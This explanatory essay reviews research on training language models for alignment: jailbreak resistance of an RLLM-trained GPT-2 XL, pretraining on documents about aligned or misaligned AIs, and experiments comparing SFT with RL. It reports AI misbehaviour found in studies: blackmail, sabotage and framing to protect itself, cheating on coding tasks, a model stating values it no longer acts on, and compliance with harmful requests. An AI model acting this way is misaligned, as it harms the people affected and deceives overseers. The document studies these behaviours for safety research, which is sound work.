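A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. In *gpt2xl rllmv3 vs betterdan ai machiavelli and oppo*, De Guzman tested a later model, RLLMv3, against three widely shared jailbreaks. RLLMv3 is GPT-2 XL trained on ten datasets in sequence, beginning with stories about an AI that turns evil and reforms, and ending with questions and answers in which Aligned AI refuses harmful requests. He ran each jailbreak 500 times, and the model resisted 344, 335 and 338 of the attempts, or 1,017 of 1,500 (67.8%) in total.

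The 1,500 attempts used only three prompts, so they give a precise estimate for those prompts but little evidence about others. When de Guzman reworded the request in one of the jailbreaks, the model resisted only 33.4% of the time.

The original GPT-2 XL is the only like-for-like comparison. *The Core Claim*, a page on de Guzman's website, puts that model's resistance to jailbreaks at about 0%. The page also concludes that RLLM outperformed much larger models trained with human feedback, but for those models de Guzman published examples of successful jailbreaks rather than a rate over hundreds of attempts. Jailbreaks also succeeded against RLLMv3 in 483 attempts, so such examples can't show that it is more resistant than the larger models.

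It would be more informative to compare the RLLM model with GPT-2 XL trained on the same amount of ordinary refusals, and with GPT-2 XL trained on the ten datasets mixed together. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the improvement comes from the stories, their order or just the refusals in the last datasets. A model that gives a stock ethical reply to everything would also score well. De Guzman started a test of general knowledge that might have revealed this problem, but abandoned it because it would have taken 58 days on his laptop. He says he does not know why RLLM made the model more resistant.

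*The Question That Changes Everything* describes an experiment closer to a control. De Guzman trained another GPT-2 XL on the same ten datasets but moved the stories about the evil AI from the first two positions to the fourth and fifth. On ordinary prompts, the two models behaved almost identically. This comparison can test whether the order of the datasets matters, but not whether RLLM works better than ordinary SFT, because both models went through RLLM. *What This Post Is Really About* also leaves open whether the method would work on models with far more pretraining.

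### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

Several groups have since tested the broader idea with better controls. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's training text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs took the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

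They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and measured how often it chose the misaligned one. Some scenarios came from articles, and the synthetic documents described similar situations, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. Others came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
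|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on the textbook questions matters more, because the model could not have learned those answers from a document about the same scenario. The model still may not have learned a broad set of values. Both sets of questions have the same format, and a model could do well on them by learning that AIs in such stories choose the more responsible option. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a weak preference to begin with, and the rise to 51% does not show that the documents about misaligned AIs taught a model to prefer misbehaviour.

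The difference remained after further training. Tice and colleagues used SFT to train all the models on conversations, then trained them on pairs of better and worse responses. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one after this training, which is hard to explain if models simply copy the AIs described in their training text.

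Researchers at OpenAI found a similar puzzle when they trained a model like o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on the same documents. Their paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three versions of the model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs, one on the same number about misaligned AIs, and one on neither. This stage is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

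On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests in ordinary conversations, the version trained on text about aligned AIs and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs scored about the same, and both matched or beat the version trained on neither. On one test, training on text about misaligned AIs gave the better result. On agentic tasks, such as coding tasks passable only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

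If opposite descriptions of AI behaviour have the same effect on the model, that effect can't come from the particular behaviour described. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make the topic of alignment more salient to the model. This could help it learn good behaviour from later training.

*Alignment pretraining could backfire* also warns that a capable model might recognise these documents as fabricated, because nothing else in the training data refers to the events in them, and come to mistrust the people who made them. This is speculation, although Slocum and colleagues' probes could often separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

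### Giving reasons as well as showing behaviour

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a constitution, a document describing the values and character it wants them to have. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier version focused on explicit principles, while the current one relies more on judgement in particular situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested ways of teaching this character by measuring how often a model misbehaved in fictional scenarios where it could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

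SFT on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new datasets of responses to the same kind of scenario with extra instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant in these responses still resisted, but explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3%.

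In another dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, with no temptation to misbehave itself. Training on three million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour about as much as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour, which suggests that it learned something that applies beyond one kind of scenario.

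Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their results fit this, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons. In the advice dataset, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit the constitution better, and without it the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons given for it. A cleaner experiment would keep the advice the same and add or remove only the reasons.

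Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that follow it. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through RL on tasks that targeted harmful behaviour. OpenAI's RL had no such tasks, which may be one reason its documents had less effect, but the two companies also used different documents and models.

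When Kutasov and colleagues turned the documents into conversations with the same content, models trained on the conversations recalled the constitution less well. The gap was smaller on open-ended questions about the model's values. The researchers think pretraining gets a model used to learning facts from documents, while conversations mostly teach it how to use facts.

A model can know what Claude is like without applying that knowledge to itself. After the document training, the models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. In one sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

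Google DeepMind's researchers saw the same gap between knowledge and behaviour when they trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing a list of good traits, on conversations demonstrating them, or on both. The documents were much better than the conversations at teaching the model to list the traits, but the early models that could list them did not reliably show them in conversation. In the end, the conversations improved the results on all four safety tests, which included agent tasks and long arguments unlike anything in the training data. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the conversations, but only after weeks of failed attempts. The best set of documents came from a description that also explained how to weigh one trait against another, although the researchers did not test the effect of these explanations separately.

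Academic researchers have published a similar method with open code. *Open Character Training* (2025) combines training on preferred and rejected responses with SFT on introspective text, in which the model reflects on its own character. The researchers report that the introspective text helps and speculate that it teaches nuances missing from the original list of values. Other language models did some of the judging, and the researchers acknowledge that this could make the results circular.

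### When later training disagrees with the description

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns trading runs to crews. The AI can follow a charter, which prioritizes the qualified crews that have had the least work, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that do one or the other. They then gave it general assistant training and SFT on 8,192 assignments where following the charter also meant picking the cheapest crew.

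In new cases where the two rules disagreed, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the one trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The descriptions determined how each model interpreted the same examples. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

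So few examples can have this effect because the other 98% fit both rules: picking the cheapest crew and following the charter. A model that always picks the cheapest crew gets all 8,192 examples right, while one that follows the charter gets 164 wrong, so the loss favours the cheapest crew. In this experiment, the description determined which rule the model learned when the examples fitted both, but lost most of its influence when they fitted only one. The model could still recite the charter after its behaviour changed, and still claimed to prefer rules to profit, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

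The researchers also tested whether a description can teach a rule that later training never demonstrates. The charter has seven clauses, and the SFT examples in this test demonstrated only five of them. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%.

Many of the charter documents contained worked examples of an AI applying the clauses. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples of the two missing clauses with the same amount of general description, the gain shrank in both models. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding about reasons, because Kutasov and colleagues added reasons to examples of good behaviour rather than replacing the examples. Together the results suggest that explanations help most when they come with examples of an AI following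 them.

The description had even less effect in a second invented setting, a programming language called Python 4. The models first trained on documents describing eight unusual rules, such as ending each line with two semicolons, and then on solutions that used four of them. As they learned these four, they became less likely to follow the rest.

RL also weakened the charter's influence. Using a different model, Gemma 4 26B, Baines and colleagues compared SFT on the ambiguous assignments with RL that rewarded correct ones. After SFT, the model that had read the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After RL without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

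Most of these conditions had only one training run, and assigning crews is far simpler than the choices developers worry about. Baines and colleagues also used published methods, and they expect that AI companies have better ones. But the experiments show that a model can retain the details of a description and still act on something else it learned later.

Developers can also reward the intended character directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used RL on realistic scenarios that call for beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas the training scenarios didn't cover and under adversarial pressure.

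## What imitation and reward each change in a model

In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the charter influenced the model's choices much less after RL than after SFT on the same assignments. Calculating what each kind of training does in a very small case helps show how their effects can differ on the same task.

### Two updates for three answers

Suppose a model chooses among three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only C is correct. The model gives each answer a score $z_i$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

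$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The gradient of a quantity lists how fast it rises as each score rises, and a training step moves the scores in proportion to it. SFT raises the log-probability of C, which is $z_C - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The first term contributes 1 to C's entry and 0 to the others. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $\pi_i$. The SFT gradient is therefore

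$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_C}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = C] - \pi_i, \qquad \text{or } (-0.7,\ -0.2,\ 0.9)$$

RL raises the expected reward. If C earns 1 and the other answers earn 0, the expected reward is just $\pi_C$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \pi_C}{\partial z_i} = \pi_C\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_C}{\partial z_i}, \qquad \text{or } 0.1 \times (-0.7,\ -0.2,\ 0.9) = (-0.07,\ -0.02,\ 0.09)$$

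The two updates point in the same direction, but the expected RL update is a tenth of the size because the model has to sample C before it can earn a reward. On average, one sample in ten produces the full SFT update and the other nine produce no update. If each method adds its gradient to the scores once, SFT raises the probability of C from 10% to 32% and RL raises it to 11%.

Subtracting the average reward, as GRPO does, makes samples of A and B produce small updates too, but doesn't change the expected update. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.3 here, so in large groups its average update is a third of the SFT vector. If C had a probability of 1 in 10,000, the average update would be about a hundredth of the SFT vector, compared with a ten-thousandth without the division. Rescaling doesn't help if C is never sampled.

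The table shows how strongly each method raises the score of the correct answer, without GRPO's rescaling:

| Probability of the correct answer | SFT | Expected RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

SFT changes a model most on answers to which it assigns low probability, so it can teach a model that Zorvathine melts in the cold even when the model would almost never produce that answer itself. RL has its largest effect on questions the model answers correctly about half the time.

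With real responses, SFT raises the probability of one particular text, while a reward for the final answer raises the probability of every sampled response that reaches it, whatever the wording.

### SFT as a reward for one exact text

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, used the same relationship to rewrite SFT as a form of RL. In their version, the model samples a response $y$ and earns a reward only if it matches the given text $y^*$ exactly. The reward is then divided by the probability of the response:

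$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

In the three-answer example, the model samples C a tenth of the time and the division multiplies the update by ten, which gives the SFT vector again. Wu and colleagues argue that this division distorts the reward and makes updates too large when the model assigns the given text a low probability, so that the model overfits to rare texts.

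Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss for each token by the probability the model currently gives it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \text{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here sg means the software treats the probability as a fixed number when calculating the gradient. For a single answer, this gives exactly the expected RL update, (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09), although the model imitates given text and generates nothing.

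The argument about excessive updates is somewhat overstated. Dividing by a small probability only cancels the rarity of the sample, and as the table shows, the resulting push on the correct answer's score never exceeds 1. More accurately, most of the SFT update comes from tokens to which the model assigns low probability, while DFT gives those tokens little weight.

Ignoring them helped in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged each model's scores over five tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. The benefit was much smaller for Llama 3.2 3B, which rose from 1.2% to 3.2% with SFT and to 4.7% with DFT. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) reports that such methods are limited when the model starts with little relevant knowledge. For instance, if the model gives "cooled" a probability of 1% in the Zorvathine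 example, DFT's update is only a hundredth as large as SFT's, so the model would learn the fact very slowly.

### Recalling facts the model already has

If RL mainly strengthens answers that a model can already produce, it should help with facts that the model knows but often fails to recall. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Reasoning* by training models to answer factual questions without writing out their reasoning. A larger language model compared each answer with the correct one, and the reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The researchers removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions, so a model could not improve its score by memorising training answers.

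The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into Google, PopQA includes many about obscure people and things, and SimpleQA is deliberately difficult.

| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.2% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| SFT on correct answers | 62.4% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| Preference training on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers | 64.4% | 30.5% | 24.5% | 5.1% |
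| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 65.2% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| RL (GRPO) | 69.9% | 46.4% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

On Natural Questions, SFT on correct answers did not help, while RL added 16 points. Training the model on its own correct answers gave part of the gain, and RL, which also lowers the probability of wrong answers, gave much more. The gap between SFT and RL was far smaller on PopQA, and almost zero for Qwen2.5-7B (22.1% with SFT and 22.3% with RL).

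These results are compatible with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that SFT on varied examples can teach new facts, because Yang and colleagues asked about facts that neither method had trained on. Their test measures whether practice on some facts makes a model better at recalling others.

Part of the measured gain may come from the grader wrongly rejecting fewer answers after RL. Yang and colleagues compared the grading model with human judgements on 200 answers. The grader never accepted an answer that people rejected, and its agreement with them rose from 89% before RL to 95% after it. Every disagreement was therefore an answer that people considered correct but the grader rejected, and these fell from about 11% of answers to 5%. If this sample was typical, about 6 points of the improvement came from phrasing answers in ways the grader recognised.

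### Moving known answers forward

Yang and colleagues used pass@k to test whether RL had added new facts to the models. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that can produce the correct answers but rarely does will score low at pass@1 and high at pass@256. After RL, the models did about as well on Natural Questions with one or two samples as they had before with 16 or 32. With 256 samples, most of the difference between the original and RL-trained models disappeared. The original models could therefore already produce most of these answers, and RL made them more probable.

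Results for individual questions fit this explanation. The researchers took test questions that a model had answered wrongly before RL and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples from that model. RL corrected about 52% of the questions whose right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% of those whose right answer had appeared at least 65 times. It also corrected 6–13% of the questions whose right answer had never appeared. This doesn't show that the model learned those facts during RL, because an answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 samples.

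Yang and colleagues used the same measure to choose training questions. For about 18% of the questions, the model gave no correct answer in 128 samples, yet training only on questions of this kind produced about 83% of the improvement from training on the full set. Questions of medium difficulty alone produced 70% of the improvement, and easy ones 31%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so a model could evidently learn much of the same material from different groups of questions.

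RL could succeed on the hardest questions because it draws new samples throughout training, and some of the correct answers that were missing at first eventually turned up. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which the model learns nothing from an answer it never samples. GRPO gives a rare correct answer a large advantage. In a group of eight, a single correct answer has an advantage of 2.65, while each of seven correct answers has an advantage of 0.38. The model may also have become more likely to find the missing answers as it learned from other questions.

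RL changed scores little on SimpleQA, where the models rarely answered correctly. Llama's and Qwen's scores fell slightly, and an OLMo 2 model's rose from 3.6% to 4.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards. Making rewards rarer had a similar effect on Natural Questions. Llama reached only 32.1% when a program required an exact match with the reference answer, compared with 46.4% when the grading model accepted other wordings.

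All of these rewards depended on correct answers supplied by people, so the experiment tests the effect of the RL update and provides little evidence about unsupervised RL. Replacing the answer key with a majority vote would probably work much worse here, because taking the most common of 32 answers barely improved on the original models' accuracy. On Natural Questions, most of the majority labels would be wrong at the start of training.

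### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Yang and colleagues' test questions had the same form as their training questions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by changing the rules of the card game 24 after training. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time, so a model that had learned to do the arithmetic and follow the stated rule should have been able to adapt.

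The researchers also trained a model to navigate city streets. In one experiment, it learned to give directions such as "north" or "southeast" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. In other experiments, the images changed but the rules stayed the same. They used Llama 3.2 Vision 11B throughout and gave SFT and RL the same compute.

| What changed after training | Before | After SFT | After RL |
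|---|---|---|---|
| Values of the face cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Compass directions replaced by left and right, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Black cards replaced by red ones, in images | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New York replaced by other cities, in images | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The direct evidence for the slogan is strong, but the results are less uniform than it suggests. With the new card values, RL raised the score by only 3.5 points, and most of the difference between the methods came from SFT lowering it. The navigation score of 1.3%, the share of correct steps, could also be misleading, because a model that kept saying "north" when the only options were "left" and "right" would get nearly every step wrong even if it knew the way.

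RL's gains also depended on earlier SFT and on repeated attempts at each problem. The model in the "before" column had already gone through some SFT, and without it every RL run on the card game failed because the model's answers were too disorganised to score. During RL, the model could try a problem several times, with feedback from a program after each attempt. Training improved the score under the new card rule by 6.0 points with up to ten attempts, but by 0.5 points with a single attempt.

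*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes SFT's failures to prompts that never varied. If every training prompt states the same rule, the model can ignore it and still lower its loss just as well. Varying the instructions during SFT removed this shortcut, and adding worked reasoning helped the model with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on the paper's tests, which included a version of the card game. Varying the biographies helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models for the same reason.

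Jin and colleagues tracked scores on the card game with changed rules throughout training and found that SFT improved them at first. Llama reached 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end and recovered to 15.4% with RL. Qwen went from 19.7% to 17.1% and back to 19.7%. Neither model did better after RL than at its best point during SFT, so Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mainly restored what excessive SFT had damaged. Their paper is an early draft, and they tested only two models. But like Chu and colleagues, they found that RL could not rescue a model after too much SFT.

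### When SFT does generalise

SFT can also look worse than it is when training stops too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions written by a larger model. After one pass, the model was much better at mathematics, but it had improved only a little in programming and science and followed instructions less well. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA, and it followed instructions better than before training.

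On several tests, performance fell before it rose. The early decline often coincided with very long responses in which the model tried one unproductive idea after another. Its responses later became shorter and more accurate. Repetition seems to have helped with this kind of text. With the same number of updates of the same size, the model scored 59.9% on GPQA after eight passes over about 2,500 problems, compared with 46.8% after one pass over all 20,480. This contrasts with the repeated sentence about Zorvathine, perhaps because a long solution contains a method that takes many passes to learn.

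Training a model on solutions in one subject can raise its scores on tests in another. After training on long solutions to Countdown puzzles, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 44.1% to 53.0% on GPQA. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general procedures from these solutions, such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. Weaker models benefited little from the same data and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its quality.

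Training on the poor solutions in NuminaMath, the source of Wu and colleagues' data, instead lowered the same model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Part of DFT's advantage over SFT may therefore come from giving less weight to bad examples. Models trained on long reasoning were also more likely to answer harmful requests, after reasoning, for instance, that the request might be for educational purposes.

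Ren and colleagues' main experiments used only SFT, so they don't show whether RL would have done better. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. SFT generalised as well as RL when both methods had the same total number of sampled responses, and better when the sources of the SFT data were also mixed carefully. A typical comparison gives RL many attempts at each problem and SFT only one solution, so some of the advantage credited to reward may come from training on more examples.

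### A trained agent that doesn't recognise a novel as a book

RL can also teach a model to depend on particular words. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text world. The agents had trained on instructions with a fixed pattern, such as "put a book in sidetable". The researchers reworded 226 of these instructions in 29 ways without changing the tasks. The best agent on the original instructions was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with a variant of GRPO. It succeeded 95.8% of the time with the original wording and 61.8% with the new ones.

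Synonyms for objects caused most of the drop in performance. Adding a word, as in "hardcover book", made little difference, but replacing "book" with "novel" usually made the agents fail. When asked directly, the larger agents still matched nearly 80% of the synonyms with the right objects, about as many as before RL, but they typically succeeded in fewer than 20% of the tasks with synonyms. They often found the object and left it where it was.

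The dorrick tests showed the same difference between knowing what a word means and being able to use it. RL on fixed instructions had trained the agents to pick up an object whose label matched the instruction, and they never needed to recognise that a novel is a book to get the reward. When Kim and colleagues added a program that replaced the synonym with the label of the closest object the agents had seen, the success rate on reworded instructions rose from 61.8% to 77.4%. The agents had retained the skill but could not reliably connect it with the new word.

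Models without RL training also did worse with reworded instructions, so RL was not the only cause of the drop. Qwen3-14B, for example, fell from 82.1% to 60.1%. But the trained agent lost most of its advantage, which shrank from 13.7 points to 1.7. Kim and colleagues did not train an agent with RL on varied instructions, so they did not test whether variety helps RL as much as it helps SFT.

### Why reward causes less forgetting

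Training can also affect abilities unrelated to the task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL at the same level of success on the new task. RL left the old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by damaging them. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

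Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far each method moves the model from its starting point. Suppose that in the three-answer example A is wrong, B and C are both correct, and the SFT data contains C. The SFT gradient is still (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9), so it lowers the probability of B, a correct answer that the model preferred to C. RL rewards both B and C, and its gradient is (−0.21, 0.14, 0.07). The always-correct distribution closest to the starting model gives B two thirds and C one third, which keeps their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.3), or 1.20, compared with log 10, or 2.30, for always answering C.

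The researchers call RL's tendency to find the closest of the many possible solutions "RL's Razor". They prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to this solution even without a KL penalty. The proof treats each update as keeping only the correct answers and then fitting the model to them, but ordinary gradient steps may not follow that path exactly. In the example, the first step raises B's score by twice as much as C's, so B's lead grows beyond two to one.

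To test the explanation, the researchers trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even by outputting any digit of the same parity, so "2" and "8" were both correct for a 4. They measured how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothes, which it had learned alongside an earlier version of the digit task. The KL divergence from the starting model on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and RL alike. In language models, it accounted for 71%.

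In the digit task, the researchers could also calculate the set of correct labels closest to the network's original preferences. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL. In a separate test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained by RL preserved old abilities as well as RL did. Imitation therefore does not have to cause more forgetting than RL, as long as the imitated text is close to what the model would have written.

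Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether RL causes less forgetting because it lowers the probability of wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that trained on both right and wrong answers from other sources preserved them about as poorly as SFT. Training on the model's own answers therefore protected its old abilities. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with a method similar to the first recalled far fewer facts than one trained with GRPO, so wrong answers may help a model learn a task even if they don't prevent forgetting.

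Changes in the weights predicted forgetting poorly. In the digit experiment, simple measures of their size accounted for 34–58% of the variation in forgetting. Other researchers had reported that RL changes only a small part of a model's weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a low-precision number format that rounded small changes to zero. With a more precise format, the models performed the same and the changes no longer looked sparse. Jin and colleagues likewise found that SFT and RL changed the weight matrices in very similar ways, mostly by rotating the directions they act on rather than changing how strongly they act.

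Later experiments suggest that KL divergence only partly explains forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that greater divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation came from only six models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined circuits, the groups of model components that carry out particular computations. In one Qwen model trained on science questions, RL preserved more of the original circuits than SFT did, but the model learned the new task more slowly with RL.

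Imitation can cause forgetting even if every example is correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows this mathematically for a simple model that chooses one word at a time. If the training answers always use one of several equally good words, SFT teaches the model to prefer that word, and this can also change its decisions about meaning. A reward that accepts all the good words does not create this preference on average, although the preference can still appear by chance when the model trains on a limited sample of prompts.

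## Whether reinforcement learning creates new concepts

RL tends to keep a model close to its starting point, which protects old abilities but raises doubts about how much a model can learn from RL. Some researchers argue that a model gets its concepts from predicting text, and RL only makes it use the right ones more often. Others argue that RL can build abstractions the starting model lacked if it runs long enough or on well-chosen tasks.

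AlphaZero learned concepts from reward alone, without human examples, whereas a language model starts RL after training on a huge amount of text. On any single question, RL can only reinforce an answer that the model sometimes samples. But training on questions it sometimes gets right could change its answers to questions it always gets wrong.

The dispute also depends on what counts as a new concept. A model that knows what containers are, and what it means to open only from the inside, can understand "dorrick" by combining the two. In a stricter sense, a concept is new only if it is a distinction that the model could not draw before, even by combining concepts it already had. The boundary between these cases is unclear because a combination that the model reuses often may come to work as a single unit.

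### Solving problems with hundreds of attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to compare models before and after RL. The rewards depended on reference answers in mathematics and tests in programming, so the RL was not unsupervised.

Whether RL appears to improve a model can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose the starting model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model almost certainly solves A at least once and has a 92% chance of solving B at least once, for an average of 96%, while the trained model averages 50%.

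Yue and colleagues found that the curves crossed in this way on all their benchmarks. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, on six sets of mathematics problems. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the largest starting model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern.

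RL makes a model's answers less varied, which could explain the crossing. But the RL model still fell behind at high $k$ when it sampled more randomly to match the starting model's variety.

With so many attempts, a model can also be right by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. The starting model solved 25 of the school word problems in GSM8K in fewer than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning. The same was true of five of the six such problems on AIME 2024. Luck is also unlikely to explain correct solutions in programming, because they have to pass every test.

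The researchers then checked whether the starting model could have written the RL model's solutions. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

On two AIME problems, the starting model had about the same low perplexity on the RL model's solutions as on its own most likely solutions.

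This test could miss an important change because perplexity averages over every token. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the starting model gives each a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one decisive token instead has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only to 1.13, although the starting model would almost never produce that token.

Pass@k cannot show whether a model has a concept. A model that draws a distinction correctly once in 500 attempts can hardly use it, and training the model to draw it reliably is a form of learning even if it adds no new answers. On these benchmarks, RL mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach. Yang and colleagues found the same for factual recall.

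Imitation did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained by supervised fine-tuning on R1's solutions. It solved more problems than its starting model, however many attempts the two were given. Training on a stronger model's solutions can therefore add methods that the weaker model lacks.

Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake its starting model. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, reports that it can. After long RL on many kinds of problems with checkable answers, its model solved some problems that the starting model failed to solve even with many samples. But failing in a limited number of samples shows only that a solution is rare, so this result alone cannot establish that the starting model lacked the concepts it needed.

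### Combining functions a model already knows

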